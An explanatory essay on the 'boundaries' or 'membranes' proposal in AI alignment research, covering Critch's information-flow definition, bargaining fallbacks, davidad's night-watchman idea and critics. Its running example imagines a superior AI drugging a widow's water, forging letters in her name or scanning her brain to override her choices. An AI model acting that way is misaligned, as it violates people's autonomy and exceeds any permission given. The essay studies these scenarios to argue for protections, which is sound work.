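# Boundaries and membranes as definitions of a protected human sphere

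## The problem, the main authors and the basic concepts

In the literature on the safety of artificial intelligence, a *boundary*, or *membrane*, is the layer that approximately separates the inside of a living system from the rest of the world. The inside and the outside affect each other only, or almost only, through this layer. Since 2022 a handful of researchers have proposed using this idea to limit what a *superior mind*, one far more capable than any human, may do. Such a mind would have to respect the boundary around each person, whatever else it did. The idea borrows from statistics, theoretical biology and game theory. Most of its literature consists of posts and comments on two web forums, LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, so much of it is exploratory.

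If a superior mind is instructed to leave people's own affairs to them, what exactly must it not touch?

Suppose a widow lives alone, drinks too much and hasn't spoken to her sister in ten years. She has said plainly that she wants no help. A well-meaning superior mind could put a drug in her tap water that removes the craving, or write to her sister in her name. It could send her an entirely honest letter, written with such knowledge of her that reading it is certain to make her stop drinking. Or it could buy the corner shop and stop stocking gin. Suppose too that each of these would make her happier, and that she would say so afterwards.

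Most people would call the drug an assault and the forged letter a fraud, but they would probably disagree about the honest letter and the shop. The rule "do not interfere" doesn't settle the matter. If it covers every effect on her, it forbids almost everything a powerful mind does, because almost any action will change some price or piece of news that eventually reaches her. A narrower reading that protects only her body would permit the forged letter. Somebody first has to define the *protected sphere*, the part of her body, mind and life that the rule puts off limits.

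The AI safety researcher Andrew Critch (2022) gives a human-scale version of the case in *«Boundaries», Part 3b*. An electrician should repair the wiring in your home when you ask, but should not sneak in and unplug the living-room heater, even if that would spare you electrical trouble. Law and custom mostly settle what "your home" and "when you ask" mean here, and an electrician has only a few ways to get into a house. A superior mind might find ways into a person's life that no custom covers yet.

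### Cells, fences and borders

Critch's proposal is to start from a kind of separation that exists before anyone writes a rule about it. Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 1*, gives these examples:

- a cell membrane, between the inside of a cell and the outside
- a person's skin
- a fence around a family's yard
- a digital firewall around a local computer network
- a lasting disassociation between two social groups
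- a national border

He defines a boundary as a layer of some kind of stuff that physically or cognitively separates a living system from its environment, and he insists that it is not an arbitrary constraint or a social norm. Its location does not depend wholly on the system's own judgement. Norms come afterwards, and some exist to maintain such separations. In one of his examples, Alex would like to hug his boss in a culture where people don't touch each other without consent. The boss's personal space is a kind of boundary, and Alex is supposed to ask permission before he crosses it. Asking permission is a *boundary protocol*, a procedure by which someone may cross a boundary without wronging the person inside.

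The last few items on the list are hard to reconcile with the claim that a boundary is more than a norm. A garden fence keeps the neighbours out mostly because they agree to stay out, and a border in open country is hardly a physical object at all. The best defence is probably that a convention people follow has effects that someone unaware of it could measure. Someone who knew nothing of the law but could watch all the traffic, talk and trade in a region would still find that much less passes across the border than within either side. This defence works well for skin and cells, but less well where the boundary could equally be drawn in several places. A commenter under a later dialogue between two of the idea's proponents made that point about property rights and municipalities, which vary with local law and custom.

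Critch also wanted a concept that covers living systems that barely act as agents, such as a person who isn't pursuing anything in particular or a country whose government is internally divided. He wanted boundaries that can stretch, move and open over time.

### How the idea developed

Critch announced his series in an index post, *«Boundaries» Sequence*, saying it would start from a gap in game theory, move through some problems in the effective altruism movement, and end with AI alignment and existential risk. Part 1 appeared on 26 July 2022, and Part 2, on effective altruism, followed in August. *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (2022) gave the mathematical definition in October, and Part 3b appeared on 14 December.

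In a comment on Part 1, the researcher Jan Kulveit disputed that the concept was missing. He said that the neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues had written dozens if not hundreds of papers on why living things need boundaries, and that the field of autopoiesis (the study of systems that produce and maintain themselves) had also covered the idea. Critch agreed about Friston and narrowed his claim to say that the concept is missing from fields built on utility functions, such as economics and game theory.

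David Dalrymple, who publishes as davidad, soon applied the idea to a concrete safety plan. He had already tweeted in August 2022 about a "night watchman" AI that would guard its citizens' boundaries and do little else. In December he used the concept in *Reframing inner alignment* (2022) and, nine days later, in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022), where he credited Critch and the mathematician Scott Garrabrant with the progress that made him optimistic. He has since marked the second text as largely outdated by the programme he runs at ARIA, a British government research agency.

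In May 2023 Chris Lakin, then writing as Chipmonk, gathered the scattered material in *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023). The same month he and a co-author argued in *“Membranes” is better terminology than “boundaries” alone* (2023) that the word "boundaries" misleads people. When people talk about relationships, they use it to mean a person's preferences about how others treat them, whereas Critch's boundary is supposed to exist regardless of those preferences. Critch had considered using "membranes" in his title but kept "boundaries" for its social connotations. In this literature the two words mean the same thing.

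Early 2024 was the busiest period. A dialogue between Lakin and Dalrymple came out on 6 February, and the Conceptual Boundaries Workshop followed on 10–12 February. According to Lakin (2024), in *Boundaries Update #1*, thirteen people attended, including Critch, Garrabrant, Dalrymple and Lakin. A second meeting in Berkeley in April, the Mathematical Boundaries Workshop, drew many category theorists, who study how mathematical structures map into and compose with one another. Nearly two years after Part 1, the specialists were still choosing their basic vocabulary. Topos Institute's *Ontological Commitments for Boundaries* (2024) describes how, after a morning talk on control theory, a small group spent the afternoon writing down every key word and symbol the speaker had used, to find out what he meant by them.

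### What each author wants from it

Critch wants a foundation for dealings between parties who may share no values. In game theory, what two negotiators can reasonably agree on depends on what each falls back on if the talks fail, and he thinks a protected boundary could supply that fallback. For AI, he treats boundaries as more fundamental than preferences, arguing that outsiders can observe a boundary by measuring information but can only guess at a preference from behaviour. He says a better notion of boundaries would help with eight known alignment problems, from confining an AI system to a box to getting it to accept correction.

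Dalrymple uses the concept as a substitute for a morality that nobody yet knows how to write down. He is looking for a property stricter than "don't kill everyone" but much less demanding than the full set of principles humanity would endorse after ideal reflection. In Lakin and Dalrymple's *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (2024), he says his ultimate goal is formal injunctions against harming people, disrespecting their autonomy and, most ambitiously, excluding them from cooperation. He takes this division from the philosopher Garrett Cullity. The third injunction matters because a superior mind might predict humans so well that it treated them as part of its environment, like the computer-controlled characters in a video game. A boundary would let the mind's designers identify the humans and count them as players. Dalrymple doesn't expect boundaries to cover everything, and he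 agrees with Lakin that clean air and water would need separate clauses.

Garrabrant's interest is more abstract. His *Boundaries vs Frames* (2022) treats the main problem of decision theory as how to think of the world as a function of one's own actions. If the set S of possible states of the world factors into the states of an agent and the states of its environment, S = A × E, the problem is half solved, because one can work out what would have happened had the agent acted otherwise by holding the environment's part fixed and varying the agent's. He prefers dividing up possible states to dividing up physical matter, because a gene, a meme or an algorithm has no physical boundary, and he expects such informational organisms to gain power relative to physical ones. He would also like to drop the assumption that everything happens along one shared timeline. He ends by writing that keeping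 information in maintains the inside's privacy, and that keeping outside features from controlling the inside maintains its free will.

Lakin is concerned with the safety of persons, and considers an intact boundary necessary for it. His compilation divides a person's boundary into her exclusive abilities to observe certain things, such as her own experiences, and to control certain things, such as the movement of her hand. He compares these to the permissions to read and write a computer file. Lakin's *boundaries for formalizing a bare bones morality* (2023) describes Dalrymple's idea of enforcing boundaries by giving an AI system the task of minimising violations among its citizens, and rejects this use of the concept.

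These aims call for different definitions. Dalrymple could accept boundaries that people help to label by hand, since he already intends to involve humans in building the AI's model of the world. Critch needs boundaries that strangers can find independently, because otherwise two parties without common values couldn't agree on where the boundaries are. A definition that served both of them might still be no use to Garrabrant if it relied on a clock. An objection that defeats one of these projects can leave another unaffected, so whether "boundaries" work depends on the project.

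### The tools

All four authors lean on a small amount of mathematics. The widow's reading lamp is enough to introduce it.

A *causal diagram* shows each variable as a point and draws an arrow from one to another where the first acts on the second directly. The lamp shines on the widow's eye, and the eye sends a signal to her brain:

lamp → eye → brain

The diagram has no arrow from the lamp to her brain, which means that light can reach her brain only through her eye. Critch's definition of a boundary is essentially a claim that certain arrows are missing.

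*Conditional independence* is a way to state such a claim in terms of probabilities. Two variables are independent if learning the value of one doesn't change the probabilities of the other. They are conditionally independent given a third variable if this holds for anyone who already knows the third. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the lamp is on half the time, the eye signals the lamp's true state nine times in ten, and the brain registers the eye's signal correctly nine times in ten. Lamp and brain then agree 82 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 for two correct steps, plus 0.1 × 0.1 for two errors that cancel), so they are not independent. But if you already know that the eye signalled "light", the chance that the brain registers light is 90 per cent whether the lamp is on or off, so learning the lamp's state no longer helps you predict the brain's.

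*Mutual information* measures how strong a dependence is. It is the average amount by which learning one variable reduces uncertainty about another, in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

Here H(X) is the uncertainty about X, the average of log₂(1/p) over its possible values, and H(X | Y) is the uncertainty that remains once Y is known. The uncertainty about the lamp is initially 1 bit. Knowing the eye's signal reduces this to about 0.47 bits, so lamp and eye share about 0.53 bits. Lamp and brain share only about 0.32 bits because the second noisy step loses some of the information.

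There is a conditional version too:

I(X; Y | Z) = H(X | Z) − H(X | Y, Z)

The conditional mutual information is zero exactly when X and Y are conditionally independent given Z. For lamp and brain given the eye, it is 0.47 − 0.47 = 0. Suppose somebody implants an electrode that copies the lamp's state directly into the widow's brain without error. Her eye still leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the lamp, but the state of her brain now leaves none. The conditional mutual information rises from 0 to 0.47 bits, and the missing arrow from lamp to brain appears. Critch's measure of *infiltration*, information that gets inside without passing through the senses, is a quantity of this type.

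The mutual information is 0.47 bits whether the electrode torments the widow or restores her sight at her own request, so it can show that a crossing occurred but not whether anyone was wronged. Mutual information is also symmetric, meaning X gives as much information about Y as Y gives about X, so the direction of influence has to be determined from the causal diagram or the order of events.

A *Markov blanket* is a set of variables which, once known, makes the variables inside it independent of those outside. In the lamp example, the eye is a blanket for the brain. But real people also act. If the widow's hand works the switch, her brain moves the hand, the hand changes the lamp, and the lamp affects the eye. Arrows in a causal diagram may not form a loop, so the diagram needs a separate copy of every variable for each moment, with arrows pointing only forward in time. The eye and the hand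 now separate her brain from the world. Critch calls variables like the eye, through which the world acts on her, the *passive boundary*, and variables like the hand, through which she acts on the world, the *active boundary*. He calls everything they enclose, including her thoughts, the *viscera*, and everything else the *environment*.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the blanket in 1988 in his work on Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of this sort with probabilities attached. The blanket of a single variable consists of its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. To see why the last group is included, suppose the widow has a lodger who also uses the switch. If the lamp has just come on and the lodger didn't touch the switch, then she did, so anyone inferring her movements from the lamp also has to know what the lodger did.

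Pearl's Markov blanket was a device for reasoning about networks of variables. Friston applied it to living things, with sensory and active states as the blanket around an organism's internal states. Critch acknowledges that his account is very similar, but he found Friston's writings too obscure about what counts as a decision or an action, and rebuilt the mathematics from Pearl's work. Others have applied the blanket to the mind. *How to determine the boundaries of the mind* starts from the commonsense view that a mind ends at perception and action, uses a Markov blanket to make this precise, and concludes that the boundary sometimes includes objects outside the body. On that view, the widow's diary could be part of her mind, and a superior mind that rewrote it would then have crossed the boundary of her mind without touching her body. Some philosophers doubt that a blanket in a statistical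 model marks a real boundary in the world, and anyone who wants to use one to protect people will have to answer them.

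## Reasons to protect a boundary rather than satisfy preferences

Even if someone could draw the boundary around the widow exactly, we would need a reason for a superior mind to protect it, rather than follow the more familiar plan of finding out what people want and helping them get it. One reason is that a mind that aims to satisfy preferences can do so by changing the preferences themselves, which will sometimes be easier than changing the world to fit them. The drug in the widow's tap water does this, because once her craving has gone she wants to stay sober.

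Critch discusses *preference plasticity*, the possibility that people's preferences change over time. There are some accepted rules for changing beliefs, such as Bayes' theorem, which gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should shift a probability. Nobody has comparable rules for preferences. Asking people which changes they would prefer doesn't help much, because their answers depend on the preferences they already have. In Part 3b, Critch instead treats letting somebody change your preferences as opening a boundary to them, so the problem is to work out when and how a person should open it.

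Across several posts, Critch gives two main reasons for relying on boundaries, that outsiders can observe them and that they can give bargainers a fallback. A third claim connects these reasons: because boundaries are observable, minds with very little in common could agree on where they lie.

### Observing boundaries and inferring preferences

A person's boundary can be easier to observe than her preferences. A stranger who watches a widow buy gin every Tuesday can't tell whether she enjoys it, hates it but can't stop, or mainly goes to the shop for the conversation. But the stranger could fairly easily find out, without any theory of what she wants, that she stops reacting to a lamp when her eyes are shut. This fits Critch's claim that observers can find a boundary by counting bits of mutual information.

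A commenter under Part 3b replied that preferences are physical facts too, and that some might be visible, as when a program's source code is open to read. The commenter granted that human preferences are mostly hidden. But hidden preferences are probably inside a boundary, and then the boundary is easier to detect than the preferences. That seems right, and it limits Critch's premise to typical cases.

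A superior mind, though, might infer the widow's preferences from her voice and her shopping better than her sister could, and if it can scan her brain, it may hardly need to infer them. One could reply that a scan takes information out of her head without her having said or done anything, so a mind that respected her boundary would have to learn what she wants from her words and actions, like everybody else. But this objection to scanning also creates a problem for counting bits, because showing that nothing gets into her brain except through her senses requires readings from her brain. There is also a technical dispute over whether such readings would single out one boundary.

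The premise is most useful to the people who design or supervise the mind. They may be unable to check what it says the widow secretly wants, but they have a better chance of checking whether it put something in her water.

### Threats and the option of going home

The bargaining argument, from Critch's first post, starts from a known gap in game theory. Game theorists predict what players will do by looking for an *equilibrium*, a combination of choices in which no player could do better by changing only her own. But when players meet repeatedly, or can talk and make commitments, results known as folk theorems show that a vast range of outcomes can be equilibria, so theorists can predict very little this way. Bargaining theory tries to narrow the range to one outcome. Its best-known solutions require a *disagreement point*, which specifies what each party gets if they fail to agree.

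A person's preferences alone don't determine which outcome counts as neither a gain nor a loss, because the standard axioms of utility theory leave the zero and unit of the utility scale arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. In a negotiation, the disagreement point, which is the outcome if no deal is reached, serves as that baseline.

Here is an example with invented numbers. The widow has an orchard and her neighbour has a van, and together they can earn £100 a week selling fruit in town. Without a deal she sells at the gate for £30 and he earns £30 from deliveries. The solution that the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950 is the division that maximises the product of the two gains:

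(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)

Here u₁ and u₂ are what the widow and the neighbour get from the deal, and d₁ and d₂ are what they would get without one. If each values money in proportion to its amount, they split the gain equally, and the widow's share is:

u₁ = d₁ + (100 − d₁ − d₂)/2 = 50 + (d₁ − d₂)/2

With both fallbacks at £30, each gets £50. Now suppose the neighbour threatens to climb her wall at night and strip the trees unless she accepts his terms. Carrying out the threat would cost her the whole £30 and him £5 worth of effort. The table shows this case and two others.

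| What happens if the talks fail | Widow's fallback | Other party's fallback | Widow's share | Other party's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both go home | £30 | £30 | £50 | £50 |
| He strips her trees | £0 | £25 | £37.50 | £62.50 |
| She has him arrested for threatening her | £30 | −£20 | £75 | £25 |
| A much stronger party wrecks her house at no cost to itself | −£70 | £30 | £0 | £100 |

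In every row the two sides reach a deal, the fruit earns £100, and nobody strips a tree or wrecks a house. The threats only change how the money is divided. Under the formula, a threat increases the threatener's share whenever carrying it out would cost the victim more than it would cost the threatener. In the last row the widow hands over her fruit for nothing and is still £70 better off than if she had refused.

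In *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, Nash (1953) extended his 1950 bargaining solution to situations in which threats play a role. Each side chooses what it will do if there is no agreement, and those choices determine the disagreement point. The economists Esteban and Sakovics describe the disagreement point more generally as the outcome of whatever wasteful interaction follows a failure to agree. It can therefore change unless something holds it fixed.

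Critch says that for many people, that something is the home. Under norms such as "mind your own business" and "don't threaten to attack people", each party's fallback is always to go home and do their own thing, whatever anyone said during the negotiation. This puts the widow and her neighbour back in the top row.

To find the fallback in a given case, Critch would first ask whether a physically strong membrane already separates the parties. If not, he would ask whether a social convention protects one and, failing that, whether the parties would have agreed to respect each other's boundaries behind a *veil of ignorance*, before knowing which of them they would turn out to be. A wall and the law protect the widow from her neighbour. Against a superior mind, the wall is useless and the law helps only as far as it is enforced, so her protection may rest entirely on a hypothetical agreement.

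Needing a definite fallback is also different from needing a *protected* one. Nash's later theory gives a definite answer while still allowing threats. So does a more recent proposal that Critch mentions, the cooperative/competitive or "coco" solution, although it assumes that the players can transfer utility to each other. In the comments, John Wentworth argued that ordinary money is enough for this, provided the sums are small enough that their value to each player is roughly proportional to the amount. Daniel Kokotajlo answered that the sums won't be small in the games that matter most, such as superintelligences deciding what to do with the resources of the universe. Even if the coco solution does extend to such cases, it would favour whoever can do more damage with less loss to themselves. The case for a protected boundary is that this is a bad way to settle what people get, which is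 a very plausible moral premise but not a mathematical result.

Vladimir Nesov, in another comment, doubted that there is only one fallback. If a bargain fails, the parties may escalate and bargain again from tighter, less comfortable boundaries, and so on. He also distinguished disregard for boundaries from bad results, since a mind could ignore every human boundary and still optimise the world towards what really is best for humanity. He thought this almost certainly impossible in practice, but still counted it among the least acceptable outcomes in terms of boundaries. Someone who cares only about preferences will find that judgement hard to make sense of.

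### Would other minds arrive at the same rule?

In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, Critch conjectures that respect for boundaries is more than a human custom. He expects standard protocols for respecting boundaries to emerge when fairly arbitrary living systems form colonies. He labels this speculation, though he thinks some version of it could be proved as a theorem.

Critch's reason relies on *Schelling points*, the options people pick when they have to coordinate without talking, because each expects the others to pick them too. Two people who must meet in Paris but haven't named a place will probably both try the Eiffel Tower. Critch thinks causation and mutual information are meaningful to a very wide range of minds, so a preference that can be stated in those terms is more likely to win general agreement than an idiosyncratic one. He also points to the Belmont Report, an American statement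 of ethical principles for research on human subjects, which requires researchers to respect those subjects' autonomy. He regards the scientific establishment as a kind of superhuman intelligence that has already had to adopt such a rule. This is weak evidence, since humans wrote the report and carry it out.

*Acausal normalcy* (Critch, 2023) extends the conjecture to civilisations that can never exchange a signal. Critch argues that they could arrive at shared norms by reasoning about one another, and that these norms probably include respect for boundaries. To most people, the norm of getting consent before entering someone's home seems weightier than a norm of copying each season's fashions, and he claims this is because only the first involves a boundary. He adds that such norms are not compelling enough for AI systems to discover and obey them automatically, and that the idea doesn't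 solve AI safety.

Wei Dai asked why civilisations would settle on norms when each could work out its ultimate values, write them as a utility function and merge that function with everyone else's. Critch answered that merging leaves a party vulnerable, because the other may have exaggerated its preferences to exploit the merger. The parties also have to choose between adding their utilities and multiplying them. Deciding whether, how and how much to merge already requires dealing with boundaries in some way, so he considers boundaries the more fundamental notion. This is a good argument against merging as a first step, but it doesn't show that the parties would keep their boundaries once they had checked each other's good faith.

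Another commenter thought preferences were a simpler explanation. People mind intruders in their homes far more than they mind other people's clothes, and even a cell might be said to want its membrane intact. On this view, a boundary is just a place where preferences are unusually strong. The widow's case is a problem for this view, because the drug might remove her objection to the drug. One can insist that only her earlier preferences count, but people also change their minds legitimately. A natural way to tell those changes from the drug's is to look at how they got in.

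*Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* (Critch, 2026) gives the fullest version of the convergence argument. Critch imagines asking members of all plausible civilisations whether stealing is good or bad, when each is trying to give the most common answer. Stealing here means violating an agent's resource boundaries without permission, in a way that predictably upsets expectations about who controls what. The argument for "bad" is short, because anything with internal structure needs some of that structure to stay in place, while the argument for "good" requires contrived assumptions. Anyone who notices this can expect the others to notice it too, so the answers converge on "bad".

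The definition of stealing excludes stable predation and parasitism because everyone involved can anticipate them. A superior mind that took a regular, predictable share from people for ever might therefore not be stealing. A commenter on the essay objected that the question combines stealing from one's own group with stealing from outsiders. The commenter thought that people asked about each separately would converge on "bad" for the first and "good" for the second. Critch had anticipated civilisations that approve of stealing from outsiders. He answers that they already accept the norm against stealing within a narrow circle, and could see that wider circles of cooperation would need it too. The widow's safety would still depend on which circle the superior mind puts her in.

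A more worrying exchange under the essay began when a commenter proposed a civilisation in which a mind steals from its own coding agents all the time, because starting a fresh agent is sometimes easier than rescuing one that has gone wrong. The commenter doubted that stealing would stand out as a moral question there. Critch asked how often the mind intervened. If it did so after more than half of the agent's outputs, he said, it would be a bit strange to call the agent separate rather than draw the line around the larger system. That may be the right way to describe software. Applied to people, it would mean that a mind which overrode the widow's decisions often enough was no longer crossing her boundary, because she would count as part of that mind.

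Critch distinguishes recognising a norm from adhering to it, and says a civilisation can do the first without the second. Humans adhere to norms partly because they fear the consequences of breaking them. One commenter on his earlier work argued that boundaries exist in practice because nobody can break through them without the victims causing serious trouble, and that this won't hold between people and AI systems able to replace them in every job. Critch's arguments don't really overcome this objection, and he concedes much of it in his caveats about AI systems. His arguments are more useful as advice to humans. People who disagree about nearly everything else have to decide what to build into a superior mind, and "leave each of us our own home" is a rule that many of them could accept.

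### Self-ownership and liberal tolerance

The philosopher William D'Alessandro says the proposal has much in common with libertarian ethics, and has urged its supporters to read that literature before reinventing it. Libertarians in this tradition hold that each person owns herself, with the same kind of rights over her body and labour that she would have over a thing she owned. Robert Nozick is the best-known modern source, and Dalrymple confirmed that he took the phrase "night watchman" from Nozick. In both approaches, each person has a boundary that others may cross only with her consent, so the drug would be wrong even if it did the widow nothing but good.

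Self-ownership is a moral claim from the outset, so it would bind even a mind that owed nothing to anybody and feared nobody. Critch instead starts from a physical separation, which even a mosquito has and which doesn't by itself oblige anyone to do anything. He gets from the fact to the rule by arguing that respecting boundaries is useful in bargaining and easy to agree on, but both reasons weaken when one party has no need to bargain. The advantage of his approach is that it might persuade somebody who doesn't already believe in rights.

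D'Alessandro also recommended the literature on republicanism, the political theory in which freedom means not living at another's mercy. On this view, a servant is unfree even if his master happens never to interfere. The widow is likewise unfree if the superior mind stays out of her kitchen only because it keeps choosing to.

In *Being nicer than Clippy*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith approaches boundaries from the opposite direction, asking how humans should treat agents whose values they don't share. Clippy is a stock figure in writing on AI risk, a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips and which takes everyone apart for the material. Carlsmith instead imagines a sect of kind, law-abiding humans who spend their own money on paperclips and stack the boxes in their gardens. By ordinary liberal standards, this is nobody else's business. He calls a wish to stop them a *meddling preference*,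 a preference about what others do within a space that is properly theirs. Any theory that ranks whole worlds from better to worse is liable to support meddling, because its ranking includes what people do within their own space.

This is a problem for a mind that simply adds up preferences, because it would count the neighbours' distaste for paperclips. But Carlsmith doesn't set boundaries against preferences as sharply as Critch does. For Carlsmith, niceness includes giving some weight to what others want just because they want it. If aliens don't want to die, that is already a reason not to kill them. A boundary then marks where a person's own preferences decide, and protecting it is one way of taking those preferences seriously.

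He is also much less confident than Critch that other minds would agree. He says this ethic takes a stand of its own, probably a partly human one, and he doesn't claim it is natural enough for many kinds of agent to converge on it. He finds the lines hard to draw even among humans. Privacy has limits, since nobody may torture a child in his own living room, and it's unclear when exactly something becomes "someone's", or whether wild animals have rights to their territory. Property boundaries depend on answers to such questions in a way that bodily boundaries don't, which gives some reason to expect different minds to agree about bodies before they agree about property.

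Carlsmith then imagines that the paperclip sect prospers. Its members acquire most of the future's resources honestly and without hurting anyone, and turn them into paperclips, while everyone else keeps a large and secure garden. He would regard this as a catastrophic waste, but he thinks it's a different kind of loss from being killed and robbed, and doesn't justify the same kind of resistance.

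### Boundaries that keep people apart

A commenter on Part 3a thought the whole approach had mistaken a tool for a goal. In the commenter's view, boundaries work so well for coordination that people come to value them for their own sake, and overusing them leads to loneliness. The commenter compared this to people who find that cars are a great way to get around and then never get out of them. Critch had described living systems that open their boundaries to each other as doing something "funky", and the commenter objected to treating closure as the normal state. A baby begins inside its mother and acquires boundaries over years, a dying person gradually loses them, and two people stuck in a tiny closet can't have much personal space. The commenter thought it better to ask which boundaries would be effective given the situation and the goal.

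One reply in the thread was that a boundary in this sense isn't something anyone establishes. That answers the closet example, where people lack a convention about personal space but each person's skin is still in place. It is a weaker answer to the examples of the baby and the dying, whose causal separation from other people does change by degrees. Critch himself sees some openness as useful. In Part 3b he calls people's absorption of one another's preferences a feature of human cooperation rather than a bug, and compares it to the channels that open between the cells of an embryo and let them build a body together.

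The objection that respecting boundaries can leave people lonely still applies to the widow, who has no visitors and has not asked for help. A superior mind that respects her boundary perfectly may leave her lonely. It could offer help, and she could refuse every time. But if the mind itself took up the commenter's question and worked out which boundaries would be effective at preventing her loneliness, she would be protected only as much as it judged good for her.

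## Critch's definition in terms of information flow

Critch's definition of a boundary mentions neither what the widow wants nor what would be good for her. In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, he defines a living system by four properties:

- It is a part of the world.
- One piece of it, the boundary, approximately separates another piece, the viscera, from everything else, in terms of cause and effect.
- Some features of the boundary carry influence outward and others carry it inward.
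- The boundary and the viscera together make decisions, and those decisions keep all four properties going.

Critch deliberately makes the last property refer to itself. Systems that act to keep themselves in existence tend to last longer, so the world contains more of them. He calls the boundary an "approximate directed Markov blanket" for short. It is approximate because every real separation leaks a little, and directed because the inward and outward channels are distinct.

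### Dividing up the world

Critch models the world as a *Markov chain*, a process that moves from state to state in steps, where the probability of each next state depends only on the present one. He writes W for the complete state of the world, including every detail of the widow's brain.

The chain is defined by a starting state, which may be uncertain, and a *transition function* T, which gives the probability of each possible next state given the present one. Together these determine a probability distribution φ (phi) over complete histories of the world.

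Critch then splits each state into four parts: the viscera V, the active boundary A, the passive boundary P and the environment E. Together, the four parts must determine the state of the world without overlapping. If each part had only two possible states, the world would have 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16. The parts don't have to be separate regions of space, so the definition can cover the scattered social groups among Critch's examples. For the widow, V is roughly her brain and other organs, A her muscles and voice, and P her eyes, ears and skin. The superior mind belongs to E.

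He acknowledges that a single sequence of moments leaves out quantum mechanics and relativity, in which observers can disagree about the order of events. He doesn't think either omission makes the concept useless.

### Permitted and missing arrows

Each of the four parts could act on itself and the other three at the next time step, so the causal diagram has sixteen possible arrows. Critch's boundary exists to the extent that four of these arrows are missing. In the table, a prime marks the next time step.

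| From | To V′ | To A′ | To P′ | To E′ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Viscera V | yes | yes | no | no |
| Active boundary A | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Passive boundary P | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Environment E | no | no | yes | yes |

The electrode in the widow's brain would restore the arrow from E to V′. A machine that moved her arm muscles from outside, so that her hand signed a cheque, would restore the arrow from E to A′. A scanner that printed her thoughts would restore the arrow from V to E′. The arrow from V to P′ would return if imagining a lamp changed the signal in her eye without her moving.

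The arrow from P to A′ is permitted, so a reflex can go from the skin to the muscles without involving the viscera. But anything outside has to enter the passive boundary before it can reach the widow's thoughts, so it can't reach them in a single step. One commenter drew the diagram for two agents and noticed that a reply can't come back within one step either. If the widow's sister speaks to her on the phone, the widow hears, thinks and answers in successive steps, and the sister hears the answer four steps after she spoke.

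This makes the length of a step more important than Critch suggests when he writes that a parameter for it could come later and isn't crucial. If a step lasts a full second, light from the lamp has time to pass through the widow's eye and affect her brain within one step. Someone who knew the state of her eye at the start of that second could predict her brain better by also knowing the state of the lamp, so ordinary seeing would count as a leak. The steps have to be shorter than the time a signal takes to get through the boundary.

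### Infiltration and exfiltration

Critch measures how far the missing arrows are really missing with two quantities:

Infil(φ) = Agg over t of I((V′, A′); E | V, A, P)

Exfil(φ) = Agg over t of I((P′, E′); V | A, P, E)

Letters without primes stand for the four parts at time step t, and letters with primes stand for the same parts at step t + 1. The symbol I stands for conditional mutual information, calculated from the probabilities in φ. Agg combines the values for all steps into one number, for example by taking their average or maximum.

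Suppose an observer knows the present state of the widow's viscera, active boundary and passive boundary, and wants to predict what she will think and do next. Infiltration, given by the first formula, is the number of bits by which learning the present state of the environment would improve the prediction. If it is zero, whatever the outside world contributes to her next thought or movement is already present in her senses. For exfiltration, the observer knows her actions, her perceptions and the environment, and wants to predict what happens outside. Exfiltration measures how much learning her thoughts would improve that prediction.

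Here is a small example. Let P be a fair bit, the signal from the widow's eye, and let E be another fair bit, independent of the first, which says whether a transmitter in the street is on. An implant connects the transmitter to her brain. At the next step, V′ copies E with probability q and copies P otherwise. (A and the present V play no part here.)

An observer who knows only P expects V′ to match it, unless the implant takes over, which has probability q, and the transmitter also disagrees with the eye, which has probability ½. So V′ differs from P with probability q/2, and the observer's uncertainty is H(q/2), where H is the *binary entropy*, the uncertainty of a coin that lands heads with probability x:

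H(x) = x log₂(1/x) + (1 − x) log₂(1/(1 − x))

An observer who also knows E is certain about V′ whenever the two signals agree, which is half the time. When they disagree, V′ follows the transmitter with probability q, and the uncertainty is H(q). The average is H(q)/2. Infiltration is the difference between the two observers' uncertainties:

Infil = H(q/2) − H(q)/2

| Probability q that the implant takes over | Infiltration in bits |
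| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 1 |

For small q, infiltration is about q/2 bits. An implant that takes over one time in a hundred therefore produces only about 0.005 bits of infiltration, even though it might take over at a moment that matters.

The same calculation applies to a leak outward. Let A be what the widow writes in a letter and V what she privately thinks, again as independent fair bits, and suppose a file copies her thought with probability q and her letter otherwise. Exfiltration is then H(q/2) − H(q)/2. Lakin's restatement of Critch's definition, *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets*, links the absence of exfiltration to privacy. It also doesn't divide the boundary into A and P, which makes it easier to follow but leaves no way to tell an action from a perception.

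### What the two measures can miss

Both quantities depend on φ, and they count only information that the observer doesn't already have. Suppose the widow sees perfectly and always watches the transmitter's warning light, so that P and E always agree. The implant could then write directly to her brain at every step (q = 1), and infiltration would still be zero despite the forbidden arrow, because anyone who knows P already knows E.

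The corresponding gap in exfiltration is more worrying. A superior mind might listen to the widow for years and build a model of her so accurate that the model's state determines the state of her brain. The model is outside her, so it belongs to E. If the mind then scans her brain every second, the scans add nothing to what E already contains, and exfiltration is zero. Arguably this is the right answer, because the mind already knew her secrets. Real brains are probably too noisy to predict this well, so the scans would register some exfiltration in practice, but the better the mind already knew her, the less they would register.

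If φ gives all its probability to a single history, nothing is uncertain, so every mutual information is zero and every way of dividing the world looks like a perfect boundary. A writer on LessWrong raised a milder version of this problem about Lenia, a simulated world in which patterns move somewhat like small animals. If φ covers only histories in which one pattern glides through empty space, many arbitrary divisions will leak very little. The writer wanted φ to include the bullets and food shortages that a pattern might meet, but found the choice of which hazards to include quite subjective. For the widow, φ would have to include days when somebody tries to get at her.

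There is also a kind of dependence that neither formula is built to detect. Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020), in *Causal blankets*, study how to recover the loop between perception and action from data, and one of their examples uses the same twelve arrows as Critch's diagram. They call the inside X and the outside Y, and show that even after accounting for all influence from one side's past to the other's future, a term can remain:

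I(X′; Y′ | all of X and Y up to now)

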